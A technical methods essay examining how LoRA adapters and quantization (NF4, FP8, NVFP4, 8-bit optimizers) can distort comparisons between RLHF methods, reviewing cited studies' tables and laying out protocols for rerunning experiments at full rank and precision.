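An adapter's rank limits how much it can learn, so a low-rank adapter may have too little capacity. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) estimates when this happens by comparing the number of bits that training supplies with the number the adapter can store. In ordinary policy-gradient training, the model learns about the reward through one number per response, which carries roughly one bit. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 responses each therefore supplies about 320,000 bits. Networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and even a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, has 3 million parameters on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It can therefore store about 6 million bits, far more than the training supplies.

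The margin is smaller on TL;DR. By the same count, a million responses supply a million bits, about as much as a rank-1 adapter on Pythia 1B can store in its 0.5 million parameters. Reward-model scores may also carry more than one bit each. A rank-16 adapter, with about 8.4 million parameters, should still have enough capacity.

Limited capacity would favour methods that learn from one score per response over methods that learn from every token, such as distillation, in which a model imitates another model's token probabilities. DPO is harder to classify because each preference label carries only one bit, but DPO also learns from the text of the two responses.

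The learning rate is a more common problem. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best rate for adapters was about 10 times the best rate for full training, in both supervised learning and RL. Preliminary evidence suggests about 15 times for runs under roughly 100 steps. Short runs need a higher rate because changes to one adapter matrix have almost no effect until the other has grown from zero. Thinking Machines Lab warns in its documentation that people often keep the full-training rate when they switch to adapters. Every method then learns too little, and the differences between methods shrink. The mistake hurts some methods more than others. PPO with four gradient steps per batch, for example, would probably be hurt less than a method that takes one.

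In supervised training, tuning can close the gap between adapters and full training. With learning rates fixed in advance, Alderete and colleagues found that full training beat adapters by 2 to 3 points for every model that learned only the verdict. They then used the same search to choose both rates for one of their two models, an encoder, which classifies text without generating any. The gap closed, and the two kinds of training were equivalent within the margin the researchers had set beforehand. Claims of parity also need enough seeds. Alderete and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues that used 10 to 20 seeds per method to re-examine earlier reports of parity. It found that adapters trailed full training by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

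Reduced drift favours methods that don't restrain the policy themselves. A KL penalty, a length penalty and Ono and colleagues' defence against over-optimization are all meant to keep the policy away from text that the reward model overrates. If an adapter already does this, a method without such a defence looks just as good as one with it. This especially affects experiments on over-optimization and on length exploitation (earning reward with longer responses instead of better ones), because the adapter suppresses the behaviour they are designed to measure.

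### Three reward signals that tie with adapters

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, to answer medical questions with GRPO. The reward came from a judge model that rated each response against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. They tried GPT-4o mini as the judge, then DeepSeek-V3.1, then the average of the scores from DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, leaving out of the update any responses on which those two strongly disagreed. The adapter runs used rank 32 on all attention and feed-forward (MLP) layers. The scores below are for 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, with GPT-4o mini as the evaluator.

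| Reward signal | All parameters trained | Adapters (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.296 | 0.295 (0.275 to 0.314) |
| DeepSeek | 0.317 | 0.295 (0.276 to 0.316) |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disputes dropped | 0.330 | 0.295 (0.276 to 0.314) |

This comparison covers the differences between methods as well as absolute scores. A researcher who had trained only adapters would have concluded that the choice of reward made no difference.

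Most of the length exploitation would also have gone unnoticed. With GPT-4o mini supplying the reward, the results were:

| Training | Score | Mean characters | Responses of 4,000 characters or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.266 | 1,610 | 4.2% |
| All parameters | 0.296 | 3,869 | 42.9% |
| All parameters, length penalty | 0.314 | 1,815 | 0.2% |
| Adapters | 0.295 | 1,629 | 1.4% |

Liu and colleagues treat 4,000 characters as equivalent to their limit of 1,024 tokens. Under full training, the length penalty removed almost all the responses at the limit and raised the score by 1.8 points. With adapters, hardly any responses reached the limit, so a test of the same penalty would probably have found little benefit.

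The paper's text gives a second set of mean lengths, 2,930 characters for full training and 1,058 for adapters, alongside the same scores. It doesn't explain the discrepancy. Full training's responses are 2.8 times as long as the adapters' by this second set and 2.4 times by the first, so they are clearly longer, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

### Why the lost ranking is weaker evidence

The intervals in the first table reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Liu and colleagues used five training seeds for their science benchmark, but the medical comparison appears to rest on one run per cell. The method effect between the first and last reward signals is 3.4 points under full training and zero with adapters, which gives an interaction of −3.4. If each score has a standard error of about 1 point, as the intervals imply, the 95% interval for the interaction runs from about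 −7.3 to +0.5. Judging every model on the same prompts may narrow this interval, but variation between training runs would widen it.

That variation may be large. To choose a rule for disputed responses, Liu and colleagues tried four thresholds under full training. Dropping no responses gave 0.314, dropping 2% gave 0.273 and dropping 5% gave 0.330. It is hard to see why dropping 2% would lower the result by four points when dropping 5% raises it by nearly two, so chance differences between runs are the more likely cause. The 0.330 in the first table is also probably a little too high, because it is the best of the four results on those same 1,000 prompts.

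The ranking almost disappears in a larger evaluation, which used 3,931 prompts and allowed up to 8,192 tokens per response. A second judge also graded the saved responses. The table covers only fully trained models because Liu and colleagues give no adapter scores for this evaluation.

| Reward signal | 1,000 prompts, GPT-4o mini | 3,931 prompts, GPT-4o mini | 3,931 prompts, GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
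| GPT-4o mini | 0.296 | 0.339 | 0.308 |
| DeepSeek | 0.317 | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disputes dropped | 0.330 | 0.347 | 0.322 |

The combined reward's lead over GPT-4o mini falls from 3.4 points to 0.8, and DeepSeek comes first under the independent judge. The token limit probably explains part of the change. A model trained with another judge, gpt-oss-120b, reached the limit in 97% of its responses and scored 0.208 in the shorter evaluation, but it scored 0.322 when it had enough tokens to finish. The near-tie between 0.296 and 0.295 may therefore be a comparison of good answers that were cut off with weaker answers that were complete.

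The learning rate is the most serious weakness. Liu and colleagues list a single rate of 0.000005 for both full and adapter training, over 100 steps. If that rate suits full training, the best adapter rate would be between 0.00005 and 0.000075, based on Thinking Machines Lab's results. Liu and colleagues' adapters use a scaling constant α of 64 where Thinking Machines Lab uses 32, but this compensates for a factor of two at most. The adapter run's training reward also rose more slowly, which is consistent with too low a rate.

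Undertraining is a more plausible explanation than Liu and colleagues' suggestion that the adapters lacked capacity. Their run used 6,400 responses, which provide about 26,000 bits even at 4 bits per rating. A rank-32 adapter on this model has roughly 66 million parameters, so it is unlikely to have run out of capacity.

The same paper compares a way of reusing the dropped responses, tested with adapters, against a baseline that appears to come from full training. The method scored 0.279 to 0.286, and the baseline scored 0.336. Adapters alone had lowered the combined reward by 3.5 points, so they could account for much of that gap.

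The study is therefore good evidence that this particular adapter setup stopped responses from growing, but weak evidence that adapters hide differences between rewards. A clearer test would be feasible. If scores vary between seeds by 2 points, eight seeds in each of four cells would give an interval of about ±2.8 for the interaction, which would exclude zero if the estimate were again −3.4. Each full run takes an hour on eight H100s, so the 32 runs would take about 256 H100-hours, plus the learning-rate search. A true reference run would also have to replace the 8-bit optimizer that both arms used.

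### Studies in which adapters hold up

Thinking Machines Lab tuned the learning rate separately for adapters and for full training. It trained Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of math problems, using a simple policy-gradient algorithm and rewarding correct answers. Adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full training, to within the noise of RL, even at rank 1. They also worked across a wider range of learning rates. On a larger and harder set of problems, an 8B Qwen3 model learned almost the same way with adapters of different ranks as with full training. Its reasoning grew longer in both cases, so adapters don't always prevent responses from growing.

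These results make undertraining a more credible explanation for the rubric study's short responses. But they compare absolute scores for one algorithm, so they don't show whether adapters preserve a difference between two RLHF methods. They also don't show how often a policy over-optimizes, because a checker for correct answers is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. Hugging Face's guide, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, explains how to reproduce the results in TRL.

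Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, come closer to ordinary RLHF. They ran PPO on the 7B LLaMA model with rank-8 adapters on the attention layers, using a reward model trained on human preferences. They had no machine large enough for full training, so they compared their results with a fully trained checkpoint released by another group. Win rates are against an older OpenAI model. The last two columns come from a separate test in which each model wrote short biographies.

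| Model | Win rate | Tokens per biography | Correct share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 37.0% | 121 | 39.7% |
| PPO, all parameters trained | 46.7% | 248 | 34.5% |
| PPO, adapters | 47.5% | 171 | 39.4% |
| PPO, adapters, no KL penalty | 48.2% | 218 | 38.4% |

Their main comparison is between absolute scores, 47.5% and 46.7%. With 805 test instructions, each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the 0.8-point difference is well within the noise. But all the PPO models began from the same supervised model, so the table also gives the effect of PPO in each configuration. PPO raised the win rate by about 10 points in both. It lowered factual accuracy by 5.2 points under full training but by only 0.3 with adapters. It also lengthened biographies by 127 tokens under full training and 50 with adapters. A researcher asking whether PPO harms factual accuracy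 would have reached different conclusions from the two setups, even though their win rates agreed.

This comparison has its own confounds. There was only one fully trained checkpoint, and the adapter runs lasted 100 steps, compared with the equivalent of 40 for the checkpoint. Sun and colleagues also found that lowering α from 64 to 1 reduced the win rate by about 6 points, twice the gap between the best and worst of the seven KL-penalty and dropout settings they compared. By Thinking Machines Lab's analysis, this change in α is equivalent to cutting the learning rate of one of the adapter's matrices by a factor of 64.

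Those seven settings test method effects only with adapters. Removing the KL penalty didn't lower the win rate, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the adapter itself restrains the policy. They state that checking this would require full training without the penalty, which they didn't have the resources to run. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (*Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, 2026) also removed the penalty without losing accuracy, in short GRPO runs on models of 1B to 3B parameters. The policy drifted further as the adapter rank increased. A finding that the penalty is unnecessary with adapters may therefore not hold under full training.

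Adapters slow drift but don't set a fixed limit on it. In Sun and colleagues' setup, KL by step 180 was six times as high without the penalty as with the standard penalty. Their win rates were highest at a KL of about 0.05 to 0.12 per token and fell beyond that, so a policy with adapters can still over-optimize.

*SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that adapters scored slightly lower than full training. In its method, a model writes a short critique of its own attempt, then learns to match the probabilities it would give each token if it could see the critique. On competition mathematics with an 8B model, full training scored 73.3%, rank-128 adapters 71.7% and rank-64 adapters 70.0%. With a 32B model, the scores were 82.0%, 79.7% and 78.3%. The competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, but the order was the same on a set of 500 problems at both model sizes.

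This too is a comparison of absolute scores, because SRPO was the only method they ran with adapters. At 8B, fully trained GRPO scored 68.0%, 5.3 points below fully trained SRPO. If rank-64 adapters don't lower GRPO's score, as Thinking Machines Lab's results would suggest, SRPO's lead with adapters would be 2.0 points. If they lower it by the same 3.3 points that SRPO lost, the lead would still be 5.3. Telling these cases apart would require running GRPO with adapters.

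The cause of the loss is also uncertain. Learning from every token should need more adapter capacity, because there are more bits of information to learn, although the SRPO paper suggests that this kind of learning suits low-rank training. The paper says its adapters covered all attention and MLP layers, but it gives only 104 million parameters at rank 128, while Thinking Machines Lab's figures for an 8B Llama imply about 350 million at that rank. If the adapters covered fewer layers than stated, that could explain the loss, because Thinking Machines Lab found that attention-only adapters learned less than adapters on the MLP layers with the same number of parameters.

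### How to run the comparison again

The order below puts the cheap checks first, because they may find the fault before the researcher has to train a full model.

1. Repeat the original adapter runs with new seeds and unchanged settings.
2. Put adapters on all linear layers and tune the learning rate separately for each method, using validation prompts. The TL;DR recipe trains all parameters at 0.000003, so 0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.0001 are reasonable first values for adapters. If the best value is at either end, extend the range.
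3. Compare the methods again at their best rates. If the method effect has changed, the original settings were at fault and not adapters as such.
4. Repeat the comparison at two or three ranks, such as 8, 32 and 128.
5. Train all parameters, and try as many learning rates for each method as in the adapter arm. For PPO, remove the adapters from the value model too, and give it its own weights if it shared them with the policy. Keep the data, batch size, number of responses and number formats the same. If the adapter runs used 4-bit frozen weights, repeat them first with 16-bit ones.
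6. Run the final cells with fresh seeds and calculate the interaction.

In every run, the researcher should record the KL from the starting policy, the response length, the share of responses that reach the length limit, and quality as rated by a judge not used in training. The limit should be high enough that few responses reach it. Otherwise the score partly measures which configuration produces longer responses, as it did in the rubric study.

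The training curves can show whether adapters changed what the policy learned or only slowed its learning. Suppose full training ends at a reward of 2.0 with 45-token summaries, and training with adapters ends at 1.5 with 35-token summaries. The researcher checks how long the full run's summaries were when its reward passed 1.5. If they were also about 35 tokens, the adapter run was learning similar behavior more slowly, and a higher learning rate or more steps may remove the difference. If they were already 42 tokens, the adapters changed how the policy earned its reward. The researcher can compare KL at equal reward in the same way.

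If the adapter arm still trails after tuning, the batch size may be the cause. In supervised training, Thinking Machines Lab found that large batches hurt adapters more than they hurt full training, and that raising the rank didn't help. It's unclear whether this carries over to PPO, but trying one smaller batch size in both arms would show whether batch size matters here.

### Using a rank sweep when full training is too expensive

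Training adapters at higher ranks still takes far less memory than training the whole model. On an 8B Llama, a rank-256 adapter on every layer has 0.70 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, that takes about 11 GB, compared with 128 GB for the whole model. A researcher with one large GPU can therefore often test ranks well above the usual 8 to 64.

The useful result is how the method's effect changes with rank. If a KL penalty gains nothing at rank 8, two points at rank 32 and five at rank 128, the low-rank result probably missed a real benefit, and full training might show a larger one. Drift and length are also worth comparing across ranks, since Rottman and colleagues saw drift rise with rank. In the SRPO results, doubling the rank from 64 to 128 recovered between 38% and 52% of the gap to full training, depending on the model and benchmark, so rank 128 still fell short of full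 training.

A flat sweep is harder to interpret because the usual formula divides the adapter's output by its rank, which makes early training almost identical at every rank. Thinking Machines Lab's curves were so close that its researchers worried a bug was causing the rank setting to be ignored. A sweep over 100 steps could be flat whether or not adapters distort the comparison, so the runs should be as long as the experiment they check.

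A flat sweep can also hide a fault that all the ranks share. If the learning rate is ten times too low, every rank will undertrain, and if the adapters cover only the attention layers, a higher rank won't make up for the missing adapters. The performance lost to large batches doesn't depend on rank either. The sweep is informative only after the researcher has tuned the learning rate and put adapters on every layer.

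A rank sweep can also show a trend that has nothing to do with capacity. Some setups, including Alderete and colleagues', divide α by the square root of the rank instead of by the rank itself. With α fixed, going from rank 16 to rank 64 then doubles the scale of the adapter's output relative to the usual formula, so training at the higher rank also takes larger steps. Retuning the learning rate at the lowest and highest ranks separates the effect of step size from that of capacity. If the method effect is still the same at both ranks, the researcher can report that it holds up to the highest rank tested, but not that it would hold under full training.

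## Rerunning a comparison without quantization

Quantization can enter an RLHF run in five places: the frozen weights under an adapter, the generating model, the reward model, the starting policy and the optimizer's stored averages. Quantizing each one causes a different error, so restoring them to full precision one at a time shows which changed a result. Published 4-bit and 8-bit RL runs often finish within a few points of 16-bit runs, though some collapse. Nearly all of these studies compare final scores, and none seems to have tested whether quantization changes which preference-based method performs best.

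| Where it enters | Error | What shows it | Restored version | Extra memory at 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen base | Policy starts from altered weights | Log-probabilities and win rate before training | 16-bit base, new adapter | 10 GB |
| Generating model | Responses come from a different policy | Ratio test | 16-bit generation | 7 GB (from 8 bits) |
| Reward model | Wrong scores | Scores on fixed summaries | 16-bit scoring | 10 GB |
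| Starting policy | Penalty pulls towards the wrong model | KL from the unquantized supervised model | Separate 16-bit copy | 14 GB |
| Optimizer state | Steps of the wrong size | Updates from identical gradients | 32-bit moments | 41 GB per fully trained model, 0.4 GB per adapter |

The reward model and the starting policy only score finished responses, so they can stay in CPU memory while the policy generates and trains. Restoring them takes time but little extra GPU memory.

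### The frozen 4-bit base

*QLoRA* (2023) introduced the usual way of combining adapters with quantization. It stores the frozen weights in NF4, a 4-bit format designed for normally distributed weights. Each block of 64 weights shares an 8-bit scale, which brings the total to about 4.13 bits per weight. The GPU expands each layer's weights to bf16 whenever the layer runs, and multiplies in that format. The adapter stays in 16 bits. For PPO with two shared sets of frozen weights, this cuts the model state for 6.9B-parameter models from 30 GB to about 9 GB.

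The rounding error can be large, and it stays the same throughout training because only the adapter changes. In *QeRL* (2025), a study of 4-bit RL on mathematics problems, the 7B Qwen2.5 model before training solved 76.3% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K in bf16 but only 70.5% in NF4. An adapter can learn to recover some of the lost accuracy, but a method that holds the policy close to its starting point may recover less than one that lets the policy drift. The error therefore may not cancel when the two methods are compared.

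To remove quantization from the comparison, the researcher loads the same supervised model in 16 bits and trains a new adapter of the same rank. Reusing the old adapter isn't a substitute, because it was trained with the rounded weights. The original evidence for QLoRA came from supervised fine-tuning. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that even there, the evidence did not establish that QLoRA matches full 16-bit fine-tuning at 33 and 65 billion parameters.

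### Why a quantized starting policy distorts KL

Suppose the policy begins as the unquantized supervised model, π₁₆, and the KL penalty uses a 4-bit copy of it, π₄. For a response y, let d be the difference that rounding makes to the log-probability:

$$d(y) = \log \pi_{16}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_4(y \mid x)$$

The average of d over the policy's own responses is the initial KL. It is above zero unless the two models give identical probabilities, so the penalty applies even before the first training update.

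The effect on training follows from a standard result: the policy that maximizes reward minus β times KL is proportional to the starting policy times exp(r/β). With the 4-bit copy as the starting policy, this becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_4(y \mid x)\exp\!\left[\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] = \pi_{16}(y \mid x)\exp\!\left[\frac{r(x,y) - \beta\, d(y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Quantizing the starting policy is therefore equivalent to keeping it in 16 bits and subtracting βd(y) from the reward for each response y. This raises the reward for any response that rounding made more likely, regardless of its quality.

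In an invented example, one token has two possible values, A and B, that earn the same reward. The unquantized model gives each a probability of 0.5. The 4-bit copy gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. If the policy is unquantized, the initial KL is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.020.

| Policy | Starting policy | Probability of A before training | Initial KL | Probability of A that training aims for |
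|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 16-bit | 4-bit | 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.6 |
| 4-bit | 4-bit | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4-bit | 16-bit | 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.5 |

In the third row, the policy and starting policy share one quantized base, and switching off the adapter gives the starting policy. Initial KL is exactly zero, so this setup passes the usual check, but both models favour A although the intended model has no preference. Training in the second row has the same wrong target. With a 4-bit policy and a 16-bit starting policy, the target is the intended model, but the adapter first has to undo the rounding error.

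If each token in a 50-token summary had an independent error of this size, the initial KL would be about 1.0. At β = 0.05, that would lower the reward by 0.05 points on average. Between responses, d would vary with a standard deviation of about 1.4, which would add noise of 0.07 points to the reward. The initial KL is small compared with the KL of 18 that Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3B policy reached, but early in training it would account for most of the measured drift.

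No one seems to have published a measurement of initial KL with a quantized starting policy, so researchers have to measure it themselves. They can sample responses from the unquantized supervised model, score them with the quantized and unquantized copies, and average d. In this example, 300 responses would give a standard error of 0.08. The same calculation also detects when the policy and reference share a quantized base, which the ordinary KL check misses.

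The error can also affect one method and not another. A GRPO run without a KL penalty doesn't use the starting policy, while PPO applies the distorted penalty to every response. DPO compares the policy with the starting policy on each preference pair. If the two models are identical when training begins, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.693, on every pair, so any other initial value shows that they differ.

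### Testing a reward model on fixed summaries

A reward model can keep its accuracy while changing many of its preferences. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, compared eight reward models in bf16 with 4-bit versions of the same models. They used 2,985 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark that labels one response in each pair as better. Four of their results show the range:

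| Reward model | 4-bit method | Accuracy, bf16 | Accuracy, 4-bit | Preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | Round to nearest | 87.5% | 82.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | NF4 | 88.4% | 88.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | 88.4% | 84.2% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | NF4 | 95.1% | 94.9% | 1.2% |

In the second row, 119 preferences reversed, but accuracy barely changed because 60 became wrong and 59 became right. GPTQ, which uses sample data to reduce rounding error, cut that error by about two-thirds on the 1B model's layers compared with rounding to nearest, yet it reversed more preferences (9.2% against 7.0%). Lower rounding error, the usual measure of a quantizer, therefore does not guarantee a better reward model.

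Reversals happen mostly where two scores are close. If quantization adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the score difference m, then

$$P(\text{reversal}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function. A pair whose scores differ by σ reverses 16% of the time, and a pair that differs by 2σ reverses 2% of the time. This formula overestimated the total number of reversals in all 30 of the combinations tested, but at least 89% of reversals did fall within 2σ. TL;DR pairs may be more vulnerable than RewardBench pairs. A 1B reward model that agrees with people only 63% of the time probably gives many pairs similar scores.

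For the TL;DR test, the researcher fixes one set of summaries and scores it with both versions of the reward model. The set needs the validation pairs with human labels, and several summaries per post from the supervised model, from a finished PPO run and from an over-optimized run. Four comparisons are useful:

- The correlation between the two sets of scores, calculated within each post. Differences between posts would otherwise inflate it.
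- The share of pairs whose order reverses.
- Accuracy against the human labels, with separate counts for the pairs that became wrong and the pairs that became right.
- The average error in each band of scores, especially the top 1%.

The first three measures can look excellent when the last is bad. Suppose 10,000 summaries have scores with a standard deviation of 1, and quantization adds random errors of about 0.1. The correlation is 0.995 and about 3% of pairs reverse. Now suppose quantization also raises the scores of the top 100 summaries by a full point. The correlation only falls to 0.991. The share of reversed pairs hardly changes, because those 100 already outscored the rest, so accuracy hardly changes either. But with β = 0.05, an extra point of reward offsets the penalty on 20 more units of KL, which is more than the total drift of Stiennon and colleagues' final policies.

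RL training moves the policy towards this region. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports significant failures of robustness in unquantized reward models as training pushed towards much higher scores. The fixed set should include summaries from trained policies, because summaries from the supervised model alone would contain few such cases.

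Shewale and colleagues also tested reward models on 1,260 mathematics problems, each with one correct solution and three wrong ones designed to be persuasive. The 0.6B model chose a wrong solution 5.9% of the time in bf16 and 10.5% of the time after rounding to nearest. But two reward models from another family chose wrong solutions less often with NF4. They did not train a policy with any of these models, so the effect on RL is unknown. They also disclose that Claude drafted the paper and wrote its analysis code, which is a reason to recompute the main figures from the scores they released.

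Quantization can also shrink score differences without reversing any preferences. On those mathematics problems, rounding to nearest shrank the 0.6B model's score differences by about 41%. For PPO without reward normalization, multiplying every reward by 0.59 is equivalent to raising β from 0.05 to about 0.085, which would lower KL considerably. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so the shrinkage cancels. A quantized reward model could therefore change a comparison between PPO and GRPO even if it ranked every summary correctly.

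The researcher should therefore also report the spread of scores within each post. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives another reason to do so. In its experiments with Pythia 2.8B, a perfectly accurate reward model that gave the policy's responses very similar scores trained the policy less well than some less accurate reward models did.

Even bf16 scores are coarse, with neighbouring values 0.03 apart between 4 and 8. In Shewale and colleagues' tests with 64 responses per problem, the top score was tied on 12–15% of problems. Computing the reward model's last layer in 32 bits avoids most ties with almost no overhead.

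### Generating in 8 bits

A model that generates responses in 8 bits and trains in 16 is training on responses from a different policy. The error also grows as responses get longer. *TRIAGE* (2026), a paper on 4-bit RL, explains that a small change in probabilities can change which token the model samples, and the model then generates every later token from a different preceding text.

*Jet-RL* (Xi, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on mathematics problems. Generating in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, and training in bf16 kept up with an all-bf16 run when responses were capped at 4,000 tokens. With a cap of 8,000 the FP8 run fell behind, and with 16,000 it collapsed after about 20 steps. FP8 generation also did worse when the task was hard for the model. Nobody seems to have run this test on TL;DR's much shorter summaries.

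Importance weights can compensate for some of the mismatch. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an 8B model trained with FP8 generation and truncated importance weights closely followed a bf16 run, but accuracy fell without the weights. The bf16 run didn't use the weights, so it differed from the weighted FP8 run in training method as well as number format. A stricter test would use the weights in both runs.

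The correction was not enough for a 30B mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through only some of its parts. A small numerical difference can change the route. Around step 700, the KL between the generating and training policies rose above 5, and accuracy and response length dropped. Using FP8 for both generation and training kept the run close to the bf16 baseline. Matching the formats helps but doesn't remove every problem, as *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) also argues. One of Qiu and colleagues' matched runs collapsed after about 500 steps because its 8-bit gradients had too narrow a range.

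Restoring 16-bit generation usually takes a single setting change. The researcher should then repeat the ratio test and check the memory use, because software can convert formats without warning. Verma found that the inference engine vLLM expanded weights in NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, back to bf16 when it loaded them on an H100. A model that should have taken about 5 GB needed about 64 GB.

### 8-bit optimizer states

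If m and v are Adam's running averages of the gradient and of its square, each step moves a weight by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon}$$

where η is the learning rate. *8-bit Optimizers via Block-wise Quantization* (2021) stores both averages in 8 bits, which cuts them from 8 bytes per parameter to 2. For PPO with all parameters trained at 1B, the model state falls from 36 GB to 24 GB.

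Errors in v matter most when v is small. If m and √v are both 0.00003, the step is about equal to the learning rate. If quantization rounds v to zero, the step becomes 3,000 times the learning rate with TRL's default ε of 0.00000001, but only 3 times with Huang and colleagues' 0.00001. The 8-bit method uses unevenly spaced levels and a separate scale for each block to make such errors rare. A researcher can check for them by feeding the same gradients to an 8-bit and a 32-bit optimizer for a hundred steps, then comparing the direction and the largest entries of their updates.

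To avoid quantizing the optimizer state, the researcher keeps the moments in 32 bits and moves them to CPU memory if they don't fit on the GPU. QLoRA's paged optimizer moves them automatically when the GPU runs short of memory, without rounding them. With adapters, the moments take up so little memory that quantizing them saves little.

A comparison can also use an 8-bit optimizer for only some of its methods. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares five methods and lists 8-bit AdamW for GRPO but ordinary AdamW for PPO, DPO and the other two. The optimizer may have made no difference, but the study can't separate its effect from GRPO's.

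### QeRL and the claim that rounding helps exploration

QeRL trains an adapter on a base stored in NVFP4, which gives every 16 weights their own scale. It can train a 32B model on one 80 GB GPU. Its most surprising claim is that rounding error improves RL. The error flattens the model's token probabilities, so the policy tries a wider range of responses and may find better ones. QeRL also adds random noise that shrinks during training. These are its GSM8K scores after GRPO:

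| Training | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters, bf16 | 84.4% | 91.2% |
| Adapter on bf16 base | 76.1% | 88.1% |
| Adapter on NF4 base | 76.1% | 85.0% |
| Adapter on MXFP4 base | 73.4% | 86.4% |
| Adapter on NVFP4 base | 83.3% | 88.5% |
| Adapter on NVFP4 base, added noise | 83.7% | 90.8% |

The NVFP4 results show that 4-bit training can work well, but not that noise is the reason. NF4 and MXFP4, another 4-bit format, also introduce rounding error, but neither beat the bf16 adapter on either model. At 7B, both lost more accuracy to rounding before training than NVFP4 did, so the ranking of the three formats fits the simpler explanation that a format performs better when rounding does less damage to the model.

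The learning rates also differed, at 0.00001 for the 4-bit runs and 0.000005 for the bf16 adapter, because the bf16 runs became unstable at higher rates. According to the paper, QeRL was only marginally ahead when both used 0.000005. Tolerating a higher rate may be a real advantage, but it is not the same as better exploration. The tables also don't include the spread across training seeds. On a harder set of problems, adding noise raised the 32B model's average score from 41.4% to 45.6% but lowered the 7B model's from 37.0% to 36.4%.

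To test this directly, one could raise the bf16 adapter's sampling temperature until its initial entropy matches the quantized adapter's, tune the learning rate for each, and run several seeds. If exploration explains the quantized adapter's gain, the gap between them should close. Entropy also surged when Qiu and colleagues' 8-bit run collapsed, so more of it isn't always useful.

Verma couldn't test the exploration claim because his hardware didn't support NVFP4 properly. He used NF4 instead and reports statistical parity with bf16 on five benchmarks at 32B. He may mean only that no difference was statistically significant.

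### Final scores and method effects

Kumar, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to comparing both methods and formats in one study. They trained Qwen3 models on 10,000 mathematics problems and measured average reward on five benchmarks.

| Training | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.164 | 0.212 | 0.451 | 0.473 |
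| GRPO, unquantized | 0.307 | 0.418 | 0.555 | 0.594 |
| Dr. GRPO, unquantized | 0.287 | 0.389 | 0.541 | 0.584 |
| QLoRA, 4-bit | 0.240 | 0.382 | 0.554 | 0.556 |
| All parameters, 8-bit attention weights | 0.242 | 0.325 | 0.443 | 0.496 |

GRPO beat Dr. GRPO, a variant with different normalization, by 0.010 to 0.029. QLoRA scored below unquantized GRPO by 0.067, 0.036, 0.001 and 0.038, so at three of the four sizes this drop was larger than the difference between GRPO and Dr. GRPO. We can't tell whether quantization would have changed that difference, because Dr. GRPO was trained only without it.

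The 8-bit runs did worse than QLoRA at every size above 0.6B, even though 8 bits are more precise than QLoRA's 4. This may be because rounding erased small updates. If the largest weight sharing a scale is 0.1, neighbouring 8-bit values are about 0.0008 apart. At the study's learning rate of 0.000001, a weight that started on one of these values would need about 400 updates in the same direction before it rounded to the next one. QLoRA avoids this because its adapter stays in 16 bits, and its learning rate was also 100 times as high.

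Other comparisons of final scores are more favourable. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), GRPO with NVFP4 training reached a mean reward of about 0.95 on GSM8K, the same as bf16, though a score that high leaves little room for a difference to show. *QATFactory* (2026) averaged five mathematics benchmarks for an 8B model and got 52.1% after bf16 RL, 50.8% after NVFP4 RL, and 48.1% when it quantized the bf16 model after training. Training in 4 bits is therefore the better choice for someone who has to deploy a 4-bit model, but anyone using the 4-bit run to stand in for a bf16 experiment has to account for a loss of 1.3 points, which may differ between methods.

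QeRL plots reward curves for GRPO and the related algorithm DAPO in several formats, but it doesn't test whether the format affects the gap between them. All of these studies also use rewards for correct answers. No published study seems to compare several preference-based methods, such as PPO and DPO, both with and without quantization.

### Restoring the parts in order

The tests on fixed data come first because they need no training. The researcher measures the KL between the quantized and unquantized supervised models, runs the reward-model test and repeats the ratio test. They then remove all the quantization at once but keep the adapters, retune the learning rates and rerun both methods. If the difference between the methods changes, they restore the quantization one part at a time, starting with the part that did worst in the fixed-data tests.

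Restoring the precision of only one part can create a new mismatch. If the policy is restored to 16 bits, the starting policy needs to be 16-bit too, or the KL error in the second row of the earlier example appears. Likewise, if a run trained and generated in 8 bits, training and generation need to be restored together.

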